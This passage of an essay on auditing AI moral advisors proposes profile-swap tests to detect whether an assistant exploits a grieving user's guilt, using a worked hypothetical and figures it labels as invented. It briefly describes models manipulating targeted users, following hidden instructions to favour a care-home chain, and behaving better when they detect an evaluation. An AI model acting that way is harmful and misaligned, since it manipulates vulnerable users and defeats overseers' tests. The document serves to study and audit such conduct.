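An argument that still persuades someone who has been warned about the tailoring isn't necessarily manipulative. If the assistant tells Helen that it explained the effects of dementia on memory because she had asked about the locks, the explanation should persuade her just as much as before. A warning should weaken an argument only when the tailoring added something other than a reason. If the argument was matched to a trait that has no bearing on the conclusion, the warning should remove the extra persuasiveness, but the study by Carrella and colleagues suggests that it often won't.

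A specific disclosure might work better than a general label such as "This answer is personalised". If the advisor told Helen, "I mentioned your mother's fall because you told me in May that you blame yourself for it", she would know which sentence to distrust. Experiments would have to compare the two kinds of notice, and they should measure both whether people agree with the argument and whether they can still judge it.

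The disclosure might also be false. A company can log which stored facts its software gave to the model, and an inspector can check the log. It is much harder to establish why the model used a particular fact, since the model's own account may be unreliable. Helen's assistant might say it mentioned her mother out of concern for her father's safety, and nobody could tell from that statement alone whether it was true.

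### Swapping the user's profile

An auditor can test for tailoring without asking the model for its reasons. She presents the same dilemma each time, changes one detail about the user and compares the responses. Economists use a similar method to detect discrimination when they send employers identical CVs under different names.

Suppose an auditor writes down the facts of Helen's case, including her father's night-time wandering, the fees, her savings and the cost of a night carer. The auditor then writes two profiles of Helen. Both say that her mother died in the spring after a fall at home while Helen was asleep, but only one adds that Helen can't forgive herself. Both mention the fall because it is some evidence that the stairs are dangerous, and the auditor wants the profiles to differ only in Helen's guilt.

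She collects 200 answers for each profile, since a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Readers who don't know which profile produced an answer then record its verdict and the reasons it gives. These invented figures show what they might find:

| What the answer did | Profile without guilt | Profile with guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the care home | 140 of 200 (70%) | 144 of 200 (72%) |
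| Mentioned the night staff | 160 of 200 (80%) | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Mentioned the mother's fall | 30 of 200 (15%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Mentioned hiring a night carer | 100 of 200 (50%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The verdict hardly changed. The gap was two percentage points, which chance could easily produce with 200 answers in each group. But when Helen felt guilty about the fall, the assistant mentioned it more than four times as often, which made the argument more painful for her, and mentioned the main alternative to a care home less than half as often. Chance would almost never produce differences this large.

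It would be a mistake to swap the profile once and see whether the verdict changes. An assistant that recommends the home 70% of the time will often disagree with itself about the very same profile:

P(two answers disagree) = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

In the example, an answer from one profile disagrees with an answer from the other at nearly the same rate:

P(answers from different profiles disagree) = 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.72 ≈ 0.41

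An auditor who knew only the second figure might report that guilt had changed the verdict in 41% of cases, although it had made no measurable difference. To measure the effect of the swap, she also needs to know how often answers to the same profile disagree.

Large audits of this kind are feasible. An audit would need about 1,250 answers per profile to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in how often the assistant recommends the home. Recruiting that many people for an experiment is expensive, but a chatbot can produce the answers in an afternoon. Auditors also don't have to read real users' conversations or use a bereaved woman's guilt to see how it affects her.

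Jain and colleagues in 2025 and Bhattacharjee and colleagues in 2026 have already run similar tests, changing what models knew about the user and measuring whether the models agreed too readily. Neither team tallied the reasons a model gave different people for the same moral conclusion, so both could have missed the pattern in Helen's case.

### What a profile swap can miss

Some personal traits should change the advice. If the auditor replaced Helen's guilt with a habit of putting things off, a good assistant might suggest a firm date for the decision. Even her guilt might be a good reason to prefer a home close by. The audit shows only that the assistant treats two users differently, so someone still has to judge whether the difference is justified.

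To make that judgement fairer, the auditor could ask a panel to decide which changes each trait would justify before it sees any answers. Its members then couldn't invent a justification for whatever the assistant did. For Helen's guilt, the panel might accept a warning about her judgement or a suggestion of a trial stay, but leaving out the night carer would be hard to defend.

Such a panel would agree less about appeals to Helen's faith. Some members might think that a Catholic should hear what her Church teaches about caring for parents, while others might call this pressure unless she had asked. The auditor could report that disagreement instead of forcing a pass or a fail.

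She could learn more by also telling the assistant to argue for the opposite verdict, that the father should stay at home. If it again mentioned the mother's fall far more often to the Helen who feels guilty, it would be using Helen's guilt for whichever side it was on. That would be a good reason to look at the answers closely, though it wouldn't prove manipulation, since some considerations bear on both sides.

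The other weakness is that an assistant can keep its verdict the same while tailoring the pressure it puts on each user. An auditor who had recorded only the verdicts in the example would have found no problem. Counting the reasons reveals more, but it can still miss differences in wording. "Your mother fell on those stairs, so have them checked" and "Do not be asleep a second time" would both count as mentioning the fall. Readers would have to rate separately how much the assistant blames or hurries the user and whether it leaves her room to disagree.

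Pressure can also build over a conversation. The assistant's first answer may be balanced, and the line about the stairs may come only after Helen has said no twice. To test this, the auditor would need someone to play Helen. A language model could do that cheaply, but simulated users can react differently from real ones, so she would have to check some of the results with people.

An audit can miss tailoring that appears only with certain users. The model that Williams and colleagues trained would pass an audit if no test profile resembled the few simulated users it had learned to target. A model may also behave differently when given a short written profile than when it has months of stored conversations, so the auditor should test the memory system that customers use.

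A model might behave better when it is being tested. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to recognise an evaluation, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Auditors can make this harder by using realistic user profiles and spreading their tests over time, but they can't rule it out.

### Who could carry out the audit

Developers are best placed to run such audits because they can change the profile, the hidden instructions and the model separately, but they also have an interest in passing. Outsiders can open accounts for invented users, but they would need months to build up a realistic history, and they wouldn't see the instructions to the assistant to favour one chain of care homes.

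The EU's rules on political advertising already entitle vetted researchers, journalists and certain civil society groups to information about how advertisers target people. A similar rule for AI moral advisors could let independent auditors test the product that customers use, including its usual memory and hidden instructions, with invented user profiles. Regulators could also be allowed to read those instructions, because comparing the answers given to different profiles might never reveal a hidden commission from a business that the assistant recommends to everyone.

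This would work best for large companies that run their own assistants. Anyone can download an open model, which is one released for others to run, and give it any instructions they like. If Helen's brother set up such a model to persuade her to move their father, an inspector probably wouldn't find out. The EU's AI Act generally doesn't place a user's duties on people acting in a purely personal capacity, so he probably wouldn't be breaking its ban either.
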